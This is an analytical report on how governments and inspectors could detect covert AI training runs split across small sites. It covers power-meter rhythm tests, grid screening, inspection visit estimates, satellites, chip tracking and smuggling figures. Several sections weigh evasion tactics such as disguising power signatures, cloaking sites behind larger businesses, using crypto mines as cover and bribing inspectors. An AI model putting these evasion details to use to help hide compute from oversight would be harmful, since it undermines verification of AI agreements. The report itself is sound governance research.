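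All the power data were simulated. The training part came from a published model that grid researchers had based on measurements. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part and have not checked it against real readings. In each simulated data centre, one main job took 90% of the computing power and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The tracker detected every run when the rhythm drifted moderately, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested. A simpler fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with no drift and 23% with moderate drift.

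The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Most commercial customers' meters store a reading every 15 minutes, so a utility's existing records would not work.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective made the work extremely irregular and hid 73% of five-minute periods. But a test that accumulated evidence over a whole day still caught 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. A very small language model trained with this disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. The increase could be quite different for a large model.

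The method detects a rhythm, and some inference, such as processing a large batch of documents, may be regular enough to set it off as well. Equipment that smooths a site's power use could hide the signal from a meter on the grid side, and some operators may install it for the grid's benefit. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate equipment that removes the signal completely.

A more basic doubt, at least for small clusters, is whether the tracker assumes the right speed for the rhythm. Parshall used recordings of three real training jobs, run on 8 or 16 chips, that pulsed every 10 to 16 seconds. The tracker searches for cycles between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, so it could have missed the main pulse of all three. It can search for slower rhythms, but needs longer frames. The detection rates remain a prediction until someone records a large training run with an outside meter.

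*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) gives a physical reason to expect power readings to remain useful. Training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, because training also requires computing how to adjust the model. Inspectors can use that ratio only if they know how much text the site processed.

Kimpson and colleagues did not compare training with mining. Parshall compared them, but only using modelled loads. In the model, a training job produced a steady pulse for a whole hour and a mine produced none. This is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because mining machines make their guesses independently and don't need to pause together. A fast meter may therefore distinguish training from mining, the two activities that look most alike on a monthly bill.

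### Could a licensed mine serve as cover?

Large legal mines already have the power connection that a hidden AI site would need. EIA listed 137 American mines but could find the maximum load of only 101. Those 101 total 10,275 MW, or about 100 MW each. A 20,000-chip site would use less than a third of the average mine's capacity.

EIA compiled its list from company reports, trade publications, news articles and similar sources. It began a compulsory survey of miners in early 2024 but dropped it within weeks, after mining companies sued. By April 2026 it had not tried again, according to the Congressional Research Service. The US government therefore lacks a complete list of even the legal mines in the country. An agreement on AI could require every mine to register, and Parshall's analysis assumes that mines would be declared.

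Registration would not be enough if inspectors measured only a site's total power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that such measurements would be ineffective where other power-hungry computing shares the building. It proposes keeping AI in separate data centres, and Kazakhstan already requires the same separation for licensed mining.

Mines are nevertheless easier to check than most kinds of computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that anyone can confirm a miner's results quickly and with near-certainty, without repeating the work. An inspector could compare those results with the electricity the mine used. A mine drawing 100 MW and using only the 3,276-watt machines described earlier would produce about 3.8 EH/s. If 32 MW of that power went to AI chips, the mine's output would fall to 2.6 EH/s.

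Inspectors would also have to look at the machines, as well as the mine's accounts, to know which model the mine uses. The Congressional Research Service lists another model that needs 20% less power per guess. If inspectors at a 100 MW mine mistook this model for the less efficient one, 20 MW could go unaccounted for, enough for 12,500 H100s.

Legitimate conversions of mines into AI data centres make the cover more convincing. DatacenterDynamics' *The crypto pivot to AI* describes mining companies making this move. CARNM's *Data center developers are zeroing in on a new target* reports that the price of bitcoin had fallen from about $124,000 to about $70,000 by early 2026, less than it cost to mine one. The article quotes a report that large cloud companies were signing multi-billion-dollar leases before the conversions were finished. It doesn't give an exact number of mines that could convert.

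A delivery of AI servers to a mine is therefore no longer suspicious in itself. An inspector would have to check whether the owner had declared the chips. One useful sign might be that a mine no longer switches off when electricity is expensive, since miners in Texas earn money by cutting their use at those times.

### Many miners, but one AI project

Miners mostly work independently. An owner in Tehran who loses his machines in a raid may know nothing about other mines, so the raid may not help the police find them. The other miners carry on, which is why Iran's seizures have done little to reduce mining there.

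The islands of a training run belong to one project. They exchange updates, and the same people may buy their chips or repair their servers. Inspectors who find one island could therefore trace the others, which is why Parshall treats finding a single island as their goal.

Parshall estimates that a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would need 13 sites of 16 chips each to finish within two years, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need 131. Suppose each site has the same chance of being found, independently of the others.

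| Yearly chance of finding each site | 13 sites: chance that none is found in two years | 131 sites: chance that none is found in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, about the rate in Iran | 6% | almost zero |
| 1% | 77% | 7% |

The lower rate may be more realistic for sites that pay for their electricity, because the Iranian rate comes from a search for unlicensed mines that often misuse cheap power. Even at 1%, a project with 131 sites would probably have at least one found.

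Finding one island would not automatically stop the project, because each island has its own copy of the model and the others could continue without it. Investigators might trace other sites through records of contact or a technician willing to talk. Parshall estimates that about 130 islands would keep one or two technicians busy full-time, and those technicians would know many of the addresses. But a careful project could limit what each person knew, so finding one island might not reveal any others.

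Investigators would at least have a strong reason to keep looking after finding a hidden AI site. Few of the finds in Malaysia led to a criminal investigation, which is understandable when each is another small mine. But a room with 16 undeclared AI chips would be evidence of a breach of the agreement, and possibly of a much larger project.

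## Could grid monitoring find a training run split across many sites?

A government that can read its country's electricity meters and enter its businesses could probably expose a large training run split across a hundred or more small sites. It would probably miss a run that needed only two or three. The main evidence is Parshall's estimate of how many American buildings inspectors would have to visit. That estimate assumes that the meter data are honest and that inspectors find any hidden computing hardware in the buildings they visit. The history of unlicensed mining, especially in Kazakhstan, gives reasons to doubt both assumptions.

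### How a developer can split a run

In an ordinary data centre, the chips exchange results after every training step, over links that carry 400 gigabits per second or more. In distributed training, each island has its own copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data, often for about 20 steps at a time. The islands then send each other their changes, average them, and continue from the average. They can also compress the changes before sending them, as in a recent run called Covenant-72B, where compression shrank them 146-fold with almost no loss of quality. With both techniques, an internet connection of 100 megabits per second can be enough.

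Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculated what splitting a run would require of a developer who never put more than 16 H100-equivalents at one site, the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unregistered. Splitting a run wastes computing power, mainly because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and averaging many of them gives a worse model. Rahman therefore multiplies the total operations by an efficiency factor, which is 0.80 for two islands and 0.37 for 34.

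| Size of run | Islands | Hardware cost | Rule that applies at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 34 | $31 million | Safety evaluations under the EU's AI Act |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | Transparency and incident reports under Californian law |

Splitting a run also limits the size of the model, because each island, or small group of islands, has to hold a full copy in its chips' memory. A large split run therefore trains a model too small to make good use of its operations. Rahman estimates that the 10<sup>26</sup> run in the table would produce a model no better than a well-designed run of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a single data centre.

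Older chips partly avoid this problem. Fifty of Nvidia's A100s count as about 16 H100-equivalents but have three times the memory of 16 H100s. Rahman recommended limiting memory as well as computing power, which would raise the cost of an illegal 10<sup>25</sup> run by about half. The draft agreement that Parshall used limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes per unregistered cluster. It also counts chips as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second.

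Rahman's figures for the largest runs are extrapolations. The efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about half the threshold of the proposed ban. The figure for two islands is therefore much more reliable than the figure for 4,706.

Both Rahman and Parshall give the developer two years. A run that takes too long is overtaken by a later one with better chips, better methods or more money, so the longest run worth starting is

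T = 1 ÷ (g<sub>H</sub> + g<sub>S</sub> + g<sub>I</sub>)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that an agreement would slow growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which makes T about 740 days. An agreement that slows AI progress would therefore also give a secret project more time, and let it use fewer chips.

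Parshall ran a modified version of Rahman's simulator with faster connections of 1 gigabit per second. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP then needs 13 to 15 islands, close to the 16 that Rahman found at that speed. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs 124 to 298, far fewer than the 4,706 that Rahman found on slow connections. The low end assumes the developer ignores the memory limit, and the high end assumes the developer respects it. At Rahman's hardware prices, 131 islands of 16 H100s would cost about $106 million before any extra memory, compared with $3.8 billion for the 4,706.

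### What an island looks like to a power company

Parshall's figure of 26 kW for a 16-chip island is based on Nvidia's standard server, which holds eight H100s and is rated at 10.2 kW. Training uses about 80% of that, so two servers draw about 16 kW, and cooling adds 60%. The total is about 20 times the average load of an American home, so Parshall considers houses very unlikely sites. Newer chips would make an island somewhat less conspicuous, because one server with eight of Nvidia's B200s does the work of about 18 H100s and draws about 18 kW with cooling.

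A bare island has its own electricity meter. Parshall used a government survey representing America's 5.9 million commercial buildings to find out how well an island would blend in. Only about 943,000 of those buildings average more than 25 kW. Most businesses also use much less power at night, while an island runs around the clock. In a sample of 796 measured buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor (average load divided by peak load) above 0.9 in a typical month. Almost no buildings in a simulation of the national building stock did.

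If the measured share of 0.8% held for all 943,000 buildings, about 7,000 would look like a bare island, few enough for inspectors to visit every one. But the sample was mostly university and public buildings, and every building in it was at least about twice as large as a bare island. Even if the true number were several times higher, the search would still be practical. An operator could run the chips for only half the day to look more like an ordinary business, but would then need twice as many chips and sites.

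This screen needs hourly or 15-minute readings from customers' own meters. About 85% of American commercial meters are smart meters that can already provide them. Measurements further up the grid are less useful, because a 16-chip island draws only about 1% of the peak load on one of a feeder's three wires. Parshall examined recordings from a substation on the Caltech campus and found that ordinary equipment caused jumps of 30 to 53 kW about once a day, so an island switching on would be easy to miss during the day. At night it would stand out, with a jump seven or eight times the usual variation, but on a second campus it did not stand out even at night. An energy balance would not help either if the operator pays for the island's power.

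A cloaked island sits behind the meter of a larger business, as Kazakh miners did when they bought surplus electricity from greenhouses. Parshall assumes that the host would have to use at least five times as much electricity as the island, because a smaller host's usage would rise noticeably. The host of a 16-chip island would therefore need an average load of at least 128 kW. About 235,000 American sites are that large. Meter data cannot show which of them have an island, so inspectors have to visit sites to find out.

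### How many visits would it take?

Suppose that k islands are hidden among N possible hosts, with no more than one at each, and inspectors visit v hosts at random without repeating any. The chance that they miss a particular island is 1 − v/N. The chance that they miss all of them is close to (1 − v/N)<sup>k</sup>. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must equal 0.05, which gives

v = N × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/k</sup>)

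With 235,000 hosts and 131 islands, 0.05<sup>1/131</sup> is 0.9774, so inspectors have to visit 2.26% of the hosts for a 95% chance of finding at least one island. That is about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year over two years. For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. The table gives Parshall's main results, assuming that the developer ignores the memory limit and that a visit always finds an island if there is one.

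| Size of run | 16-chip islands | Visits a year | 128-chip islands | Visits a year | Visits a year if island size is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 2 | 8,239 | 39,966 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 18 | 1,627 | 6,748 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 174 | 181 | 804 |

Larger islands are easier to find, even though the developer needs fewer of them, because fewer businesses are big enough to hide one. A 2,048-chip island draws 3.3 MW, and Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites could hide it. Visiting 329 of those sites a year would be enough. A developer therefore does best with the smallest islands, until the number of people involved becomes a problem.

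Whether 95% is high enough depends on what the developer stands to gain. In the model of deterrence that Parshall uses, a rational developer goes ahead only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

At a 95% chance of detection, a developer would expect to benefit from hiding a training run only if the gain were more than 19 times the penalty. A developer who expects a decisive lead in AI might believe it is. Raising the target to 99% takes about 1.4 times as many visits, so a government that fears such developers could aim for the higher target.

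### How many islands would the screen miss?

The table also assumes that the electricity data reveal every island whose host is less than five times its size. Parshall tested this with a deliberately simple screen that flags a customer whose monthly electricity use rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. He added the load of a simulated island to real readings from 804 meters at 14 sites. When the results were weighted to match American businesses, the screen missed 17% to 26% of the islands.

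Those misses matter because there are three to seven times as many businesses of this size as larger hosts, which number 235,000. Adding the missed businesses to the pool for random visits nearly doubles the number of visits needed to find a run split across 16-chip islands. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, that number would rise to about 5,000 a year.

False alarms could take up more of the inspectors' time. The same screen flagged 17 of the 804 meters with no island added, usually a sign that a business had grown or changed its equipment. About 1.2 million American accounts average at least as much as a 16-chip island. If the screen flagged the same share of them, it would produce roughly 26,000 false alarms a year. Parshall's counts do not include visits to check them. Some businesses could perhaps explain the increase with an invoice, such as a bakery's for a new oven, but the other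 false alarms would need a visit. The total workload for a 10<sup>26</sup> run would then be closer to all of OSHA's inspections than to a tenth of them.

A stricter version of the screen, which also required a rise in the customer's load factor, flagged only four of the 804 meters, but it missed 46% to 69% of the islands the simple version had caught. Looking for the rhythm of training does not solve the problem yet, because a detector on each of America's 200,000 feeders would produce about 6 million false alarms a month if each gave one a day, as Parshall's was set to do.

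All these error rates come from a small set of mostly campus buildings over one pair of years. A power company could get much more reliable estimates by running the screen on its own customers' records and visiting a sample of the flagged customers.

### Why smaller runs are harder to catch

When there are many islands, the formula is close to v = 3N/k, so halving the number of islands doubles the number of visits needed. Smaller projects are therefore harder to find, which makes random inspection a poor way to enforce the draft agreement's proposed ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Parshall's results start at ten times that size. Rahman thinks a 10<sup>24</sup> run needs two islands, and for two islands the formula gives about 91,000 visits a year, three times as many as OSHA makes.

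How much this matters depends on how large a dangerous run has to be, and recent evidence points to smaller runs than many people assumed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. A secret project with Anthropic's methods might therefore match a leading model of 2026 with 131 islands or fewer. If it needed only 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, it could use 39 islands, and inspectors would have to make about 8,700 visits a year.

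The anonymous commenter backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that this is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, since unmonitored chips could become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers expected. Someone replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. The worry is still reasonable, but a secret project would also need Anthropic's data and expertise, which are harder to obtain than 2,000 chips.

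Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improve, the operations needed to train an AI to a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a project that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would need 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years, and the number of visits would rise from 2,650 to 24,100 a year. Rahman expects slower software progress under an agreement, and at that rate the same change would take nearly six years. The falling requirement is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict AI research as well as chips.

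Governments would have to rely more on other methods against small projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that splitting a run into small clusters makes inspections harder, but whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work. Rahman also favours both methods and rates them as highly effective against private groups. Whistleblowers would be much less effective against a state, which can threaten its own staff. Limits on internet speed would be extremely burdensome for everyone else, and monitoring traffic would achieve little, because the islands need less than 40 megabits per second and can make their traffic look irregular.

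### When a visit finds nothing

An inspector can visit the right building and still miss the island. The operator may have switched it off, moved it, or put the servers among ordinary ones. About 116,000 American commercial buildings report having a data-centre room, so a rack of servers is not suspicious in itself. If d is the chance that a visit to the right host succeeds, the number of visits becomes

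v = N × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/k</sup>) ÷ d

Nobody has measured d. Parshall tried values of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which are optimistic for a site whose operator has paid someone to warn them. The next table extends the calculation to lower values of d for a training run split across 131 islands.

| Chance that a visit finds the island | Visits a year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2,650 |
| 50% | 5,300 |
| 10% | 26,500 |
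| 5% | 53,000 |
| 1% | about 267,000 |

Once d falls below about 2.3%, inspectors can visit all 235,000 hosts once and still not reach 95%. The last row therefore requires more than two visits to each host in two years, and it assumes that each visit has an independent chance of success. That assumption fails if a bribed official warns the owner before every visit, because five visits are then no more likely to succeed than one. As d approaches zero, the required number of visits grows without limit.

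The relevant d would also be below the average for all businesses, because a developer would choose hosts where a visit is least likely to succeed. Even in a largely honest country, a few corrupt inspectors might protect most of one project's sites while hardly changing the national average.

The power company can cause the same failure earlier, when it lists the possible hosts. In Kazakhstan, investigators accused suppliers of selling miners power meant for households. A supplier doing the same for an AI project could record the island's electricity as household use, which would keep the building off the list that inspectors draw from. Independent meters further up the grid would make this harder, for the same reasons as with mines.

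### What Iran's seizure rate would mean for an AI project

The mining record is a rough check on these numbers because it comes from real searches, including their errors and bribes. At Iran's seizure rate of about 10% a year, an AI project with ten independent sites would have an 88% chance of having at least one found within two years (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>).

In Parshall's model, a 10% yearly risk means visiting a tenth of the 235,000 hosts each year, or 23,500 visits, assuming every visit succeeds. That is almost exactly the effort he calculates for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the risks were equal and independent, the level of enforcement that did little to reduce mining would be enough to catch most AI projects of that size.

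The risks at different sites are unlikely to be independent, since one project's sites may share a protector. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a powerful official shields all ten sites, making the risk zero, and a 50% chance that nobody does, making the risk for each site 20% a year. The average risk is still 10%, but the chance of at least one find falls from 88% to 49%. Ten sites of a state-backed project would almost certainly share a protector, which would be rare for ten mines with different owners.

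Sites that pay full price for their power would probably also face a lower risk of being found than Iran's mines, because the power company would have no losses to investigate. If each site's risk were 1% a year, the chance of finding at least one of ten sites would be only 18%. Iran's 10% is also a figure for machines rather than sites, so a few raids on large mines could account for much of it.

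The seizure rate is therefore best used to test an inspection plan. Planners who expect inspectors to find more than a tenth of the sites each year, which is more than Iran achieved, should explain what would make the difference, such as better meter data or the right to enter randomly chosen buildings.

### Why Parshall is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten

Koopmanschap and Barten are much more pessimistic. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first thing to fail as the permitted size of a training run falls. In their analysis, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is mostly detectable, but one with 100 has no distinctive power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI through its chips, also calls the assumption that advanced training happens in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile".

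Part of the disagreement is about facts, and Parshall has the better data. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a steady 100 kW load would blend in with millions of American businesses, but their source counts buildings by floor area. Parshall counts them by electricity use and finds fewer than a million that average even 25 kW, and very few of the measured ones had a steady load. A bare island is therefore much more conspicuous than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest.

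Koopmanschap and Barten also set a stricter standard of success than Parshall. They count detection as solved only when no site above the limit remains unknown, while Parshall asks for a 95% chance of finding one island out of many. To have the same chance of finding all 131 islands, inspectors could leave out only about 90 of the 235,000 hosts. Parshall's standard makes sense if finding one island leads investigators to the rest of the project, or if fear of a single find is enough to deter the project. It is too weak if the agreement has to account for every chip.

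A larger difference is whether the meter data can be trusted. Parshall limits his conclusion to a country that trusts measurements from its own grid and its customers' meters. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that monitoring power requires the utilities' cooperation, which a hostile government could refuse or fake. They add that an operator could avoid the grid by generating its own electricity, a possibility Parshall leaves for later work.

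Parshall's plan also depends on the right to enter thousands of ordinary businesses chosen at random. He notes that American law protects commercial customers less than households, and that officials can obtain administrative warrants. Such access would be extraordinary between rival states. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year under their last arms treaty, according to Rahman. Finding a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 150 times as many visits.

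The remaining difference is how much a search may cost. Parshall treats 30,000 visits a year as affordable because OSHA already makes that many. Koopmanschap and Barten set no budget and leave legal and commercial obstacles out of their analysis. They ask whether a site's outward signs reveal it, but a random visit can find a site even without such signs. A government would presumably pay for far more than 30,000 visits if it feared human extinction, but might not pay for 3,000 if it regarded AI as an ordinary industry.

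Given these differences, the remaining dispute is fairly narrow. Parshall makes a good case that a government could find a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or more on its own territory if its power companies and inspectors are honest. But the number of visits in his own table rises ninefold when the run is a tenth of that size, which supports Koopmanschap and Barten's view that detection gets harder as the limit falls. Their pessimism is justified for a project that has only two islands or that the government itself is hiding.

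## What could outsiders do if the host government would not help?

Searching a power grid for hidden AI chips requires accurate meter data and permission to enter buildings. A government that is running the project itself, or does not care about it, can refuse both. Other countries would then have to rely on satellites, intelligence, records of chip sales and people willing to talk. Arms-control treaties use the term "national technical means" for tools such as satellites and intercepted communications, which let one state check on another without its consent. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means or hide anything from them, but states outside the agreement are not bound by this promise.

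Outsiders could tell from mining pool data, without entering China, that the country still had a large share of the world's hashrate months after it banned mining. An AI training run has no public pool, so outsiders have to find its building, its chips or somebody who knows about it.

### What satellites can see

Satellite images can't show chips indoors, but they can show the equipment that removes their heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100-equivalents give off about 10 MW, and a site of that size normally has rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A 1 MW site is harder to identify because it can use air-cooled chillers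 like those on the roofs of many hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10 MW for reliable detection relies on a single analysis. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres, and it found every one in its sample above 10 MW and none below. But the sample had only four below 10 MW, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the results would fit any limit between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. The test shows that one person's software can find large, undisguised sites, but not how small a site a government could find.

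A limit in megawatts also allows more computing every year as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Lisa Thiergart and Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, cites an estimate that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that can run 10,000 H100-equivalents today could run about 41,000 in three years.

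Even today, a site below the limit could train a powerful model. Scher and Thiergart put the load of 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW. At the training speed the draft agreement assumes, those chips would reach the proposed ban threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than two and a half days and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about eight months. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that. Satellites would also have been nearly useless against most of the known hidden mines. The average mine that officials found in Tehran province drew 46 kW, less than 0.5% of the limit.

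### Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres

The research group Epoch AI's catalogue of large AI data centres is the best public record of what satellites can do. Epoch AI usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or an existing database, then uses satellite images to find the exact site. Its staff look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. After *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, for example, they searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, then confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

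They can also estimate a site's size from the air:

power used by the computers = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment. A cooling unit's capacity depends on the number and size of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit for the same building implies about 212 MW. Epoch thinks its power estimates are usually less accurate, with 80% of them within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

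In November 2025, Epoch estimated that the catalogue covered 15% of the world's AI computing power. By 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total and the computing power at each site are also estimates.

The 46% figure is not a detection rate for hidden sites, because most owners of these data centres announced them, applied for permits or built them where reporters could see them. Many of the missing sites are probably not hidden either, since Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and most of those it has covered so far are in the United States. The computers at the 96 data centres it lists can draw 15.1 GW in total, an average of 157 MW per site, which is nearly sixteen times the proposed limit for reliable detection. Testing whether satellites can find concealed sites would require one team to hide a site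 and another to look for it without being told where it was.

Amazon's standard data centre lacks the main clue, obvious fans outside, even though it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips and probably uses more than 10 MW. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. A government that wanted to hide a site could choose a less conspicuous design or supply power from outside the civilian grid. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

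Analysts could also mistake a large cryptocurrency mine for an AI training site in satellite images, because both need a substation and plenty of ventilation. A mine would have less use for backup generators, since it loses only a little income in a power cut. A site without generators is therefore more likely to be a mine, but a secret training project could also do without them if it saved its progress often.

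### Why track chips instead of buildings?

Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it had the chips. Twenty of these clusters could together do the work of one with 100,000 chips, and a government could afford to split the run this way even if that made it 30% more expensive. They therefore want inspectors to concentrate on the chips, although they would monitor data centres as well. Searching data centres also wastes effort, because more than 80% of the electricity they used in 2024 went to computing other than AI. Some also run secret government networks that no state would open to foreign inspectors.

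Under a tracking system, inspectors would record each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and sale until it reached a monitored building. They could then count the chips there and install cameras to check that none left. Future chips might report their own location by answering messages from servers in known places. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km from the server, because the signal travels both ways and can't go faster than light. This works only if nobody can copy the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

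AI chips are a good target because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 relevant factories.

Mining machines also come mainly from three manufacturers, but that did not help governments stop mining. Iran and Abkhazia had no authority over the factories and could only try to stop machines at the border. China banned mining but let its companies keep making and selling the machines. A concentrated supply chain is useful only if the countries that host it agree to control it. For AI chips, many of those countries are American allies, and the United States already restricts exports.

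If a host government refuses to let inspectors in, outsiders can't check on chips that have already arrived, so chip tracking becomes an embargo on new ones. An embargo could work well against a country that has few chips and can't make its own. It would take much longer to work against China, which has a large stock of chips and a growing chip industry.

### How many chips get past export controls?

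The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million.

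Epoch made the estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists have reported as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, which gave 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, and gave 700,000. The agreement between the two results supports the estimate only mildly, because both have very wide ranges and the two methods use some of the same cases.

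Two cases make up almost 90% of the reported chips. In the first, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that sent servers on to China. They specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia counted the company's equipment, it found about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 unexplained, just as an energy balance reveals missing electricity, but it doesn't show that the chips went to China. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

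The detection rate is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch borrowed it from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities catch about 25% and 33% of cases, respectively. Epoch gives the upper end of its range as 80% in one place and 60% in another. A true rate of 10% would mean far more smuggling than a rate of 60%.

These figures are strong evidence against relying on export controls alone, but weaker evidence against full chip tracking, because nobody followed each chip after its sale. With a tracking system, inspectors would have noticed a gap of 50,000 chips at their next count. But the system would have to be extremely reliable. The world has about 20 million advanced AI chips, so losing track of only one in a thousand would leave 20,000 unaccounted for. By Parshall's estimate, 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in two years.

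### Customs, bank records and informers

Export officials have had some success with large shipments. The US Commerce Department held Supermicro's shipments to the suspected front company well before prosecutors publicized their allegations. Checks on buyers are less reliable. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, yet Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

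Bank and sales records should be most useful for finding large buyers. At the price in the draft agreement, 5,000 H100s cost about $156 million, while 16 cost about $500,000, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary business purchase. Investigators can also use financial records to trace past sales. Epoch assumes a higher detection rate for chips than for some other smuggled goods because catching a regular smuggler can reveal years of earlier sales.

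Sellers of smuggled chips talk surprisingly freely. In 2024, reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* made direct contact with 25 of more than 70 distributors, and *The New York Times* spoke to 11 of nearly 100. Selling these chips is legal within China, so the sellers had less to fear than people working on a secret government project would. The draft agreement would offer informers and their families asylum and travel documents. It would not offer payment, because a government might see payment as a bribe to betray it.

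States have exposed secret weapons programmes with this kind of intelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents and satellite images about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. Intelligence also led the agency to demand an inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production. These cases are encouraging, but 16 chips fit in a cupboard and would probably be harder to find than an enrichment plant, which is a large industrial site.

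Scher and colleagues rated how useful each method would be for checking on another country. For each method, the table gives the smallest cluster for which they consider it very useful and what the method would need from the host.

| Method | Smallest cluster (H100-equivalents) | Help needed from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000 | None for satellites, airspace for aircraft |
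| Electricity monitoring | 10,000 | Data from power companies |
| Inspections | 100 | Access to buildings |
| Supply-chain records | 16 | Little, if the sellers are abroad |
| Watching the black market | 16 | Little |
| Informers | 16 | None |

The ratings are judgements, but the satellite rating agrees with Clymer's results, since 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW. When clusters are small and the host won't cooperate, the remaining methods depend on sales records and people, and neither guarantees that investigators will find a particular site.

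### Did sanctions on BitRiver reduce Russian mining?

Outsiders can also put pressure on a host or its companies. The clearest attempt involving mining came on 20 April 2022, when the U.S. Treasury sanctioned a mining firm for the first time. It targeted BitRiver, Russia's largest mining company, and ten of its subsidiaries. BitRiver operated openly and had clients from several countries, so the case is a test of pressure on mining that the host accepts.

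The Treasury expected sanctions to work because Russian miners depended on imported machines and payments in ordinary money. Lopez-Casero and Furst (2022), of the law firm Nixon Peabody, explained that Americans could no longer deal with BitRiver and that foreigners who did risked sanctions themselves. An executive at a German data-centre company told the Taipei Times (2022) that the measures could reduce the computing power available for Bitcoin mining worldwide.

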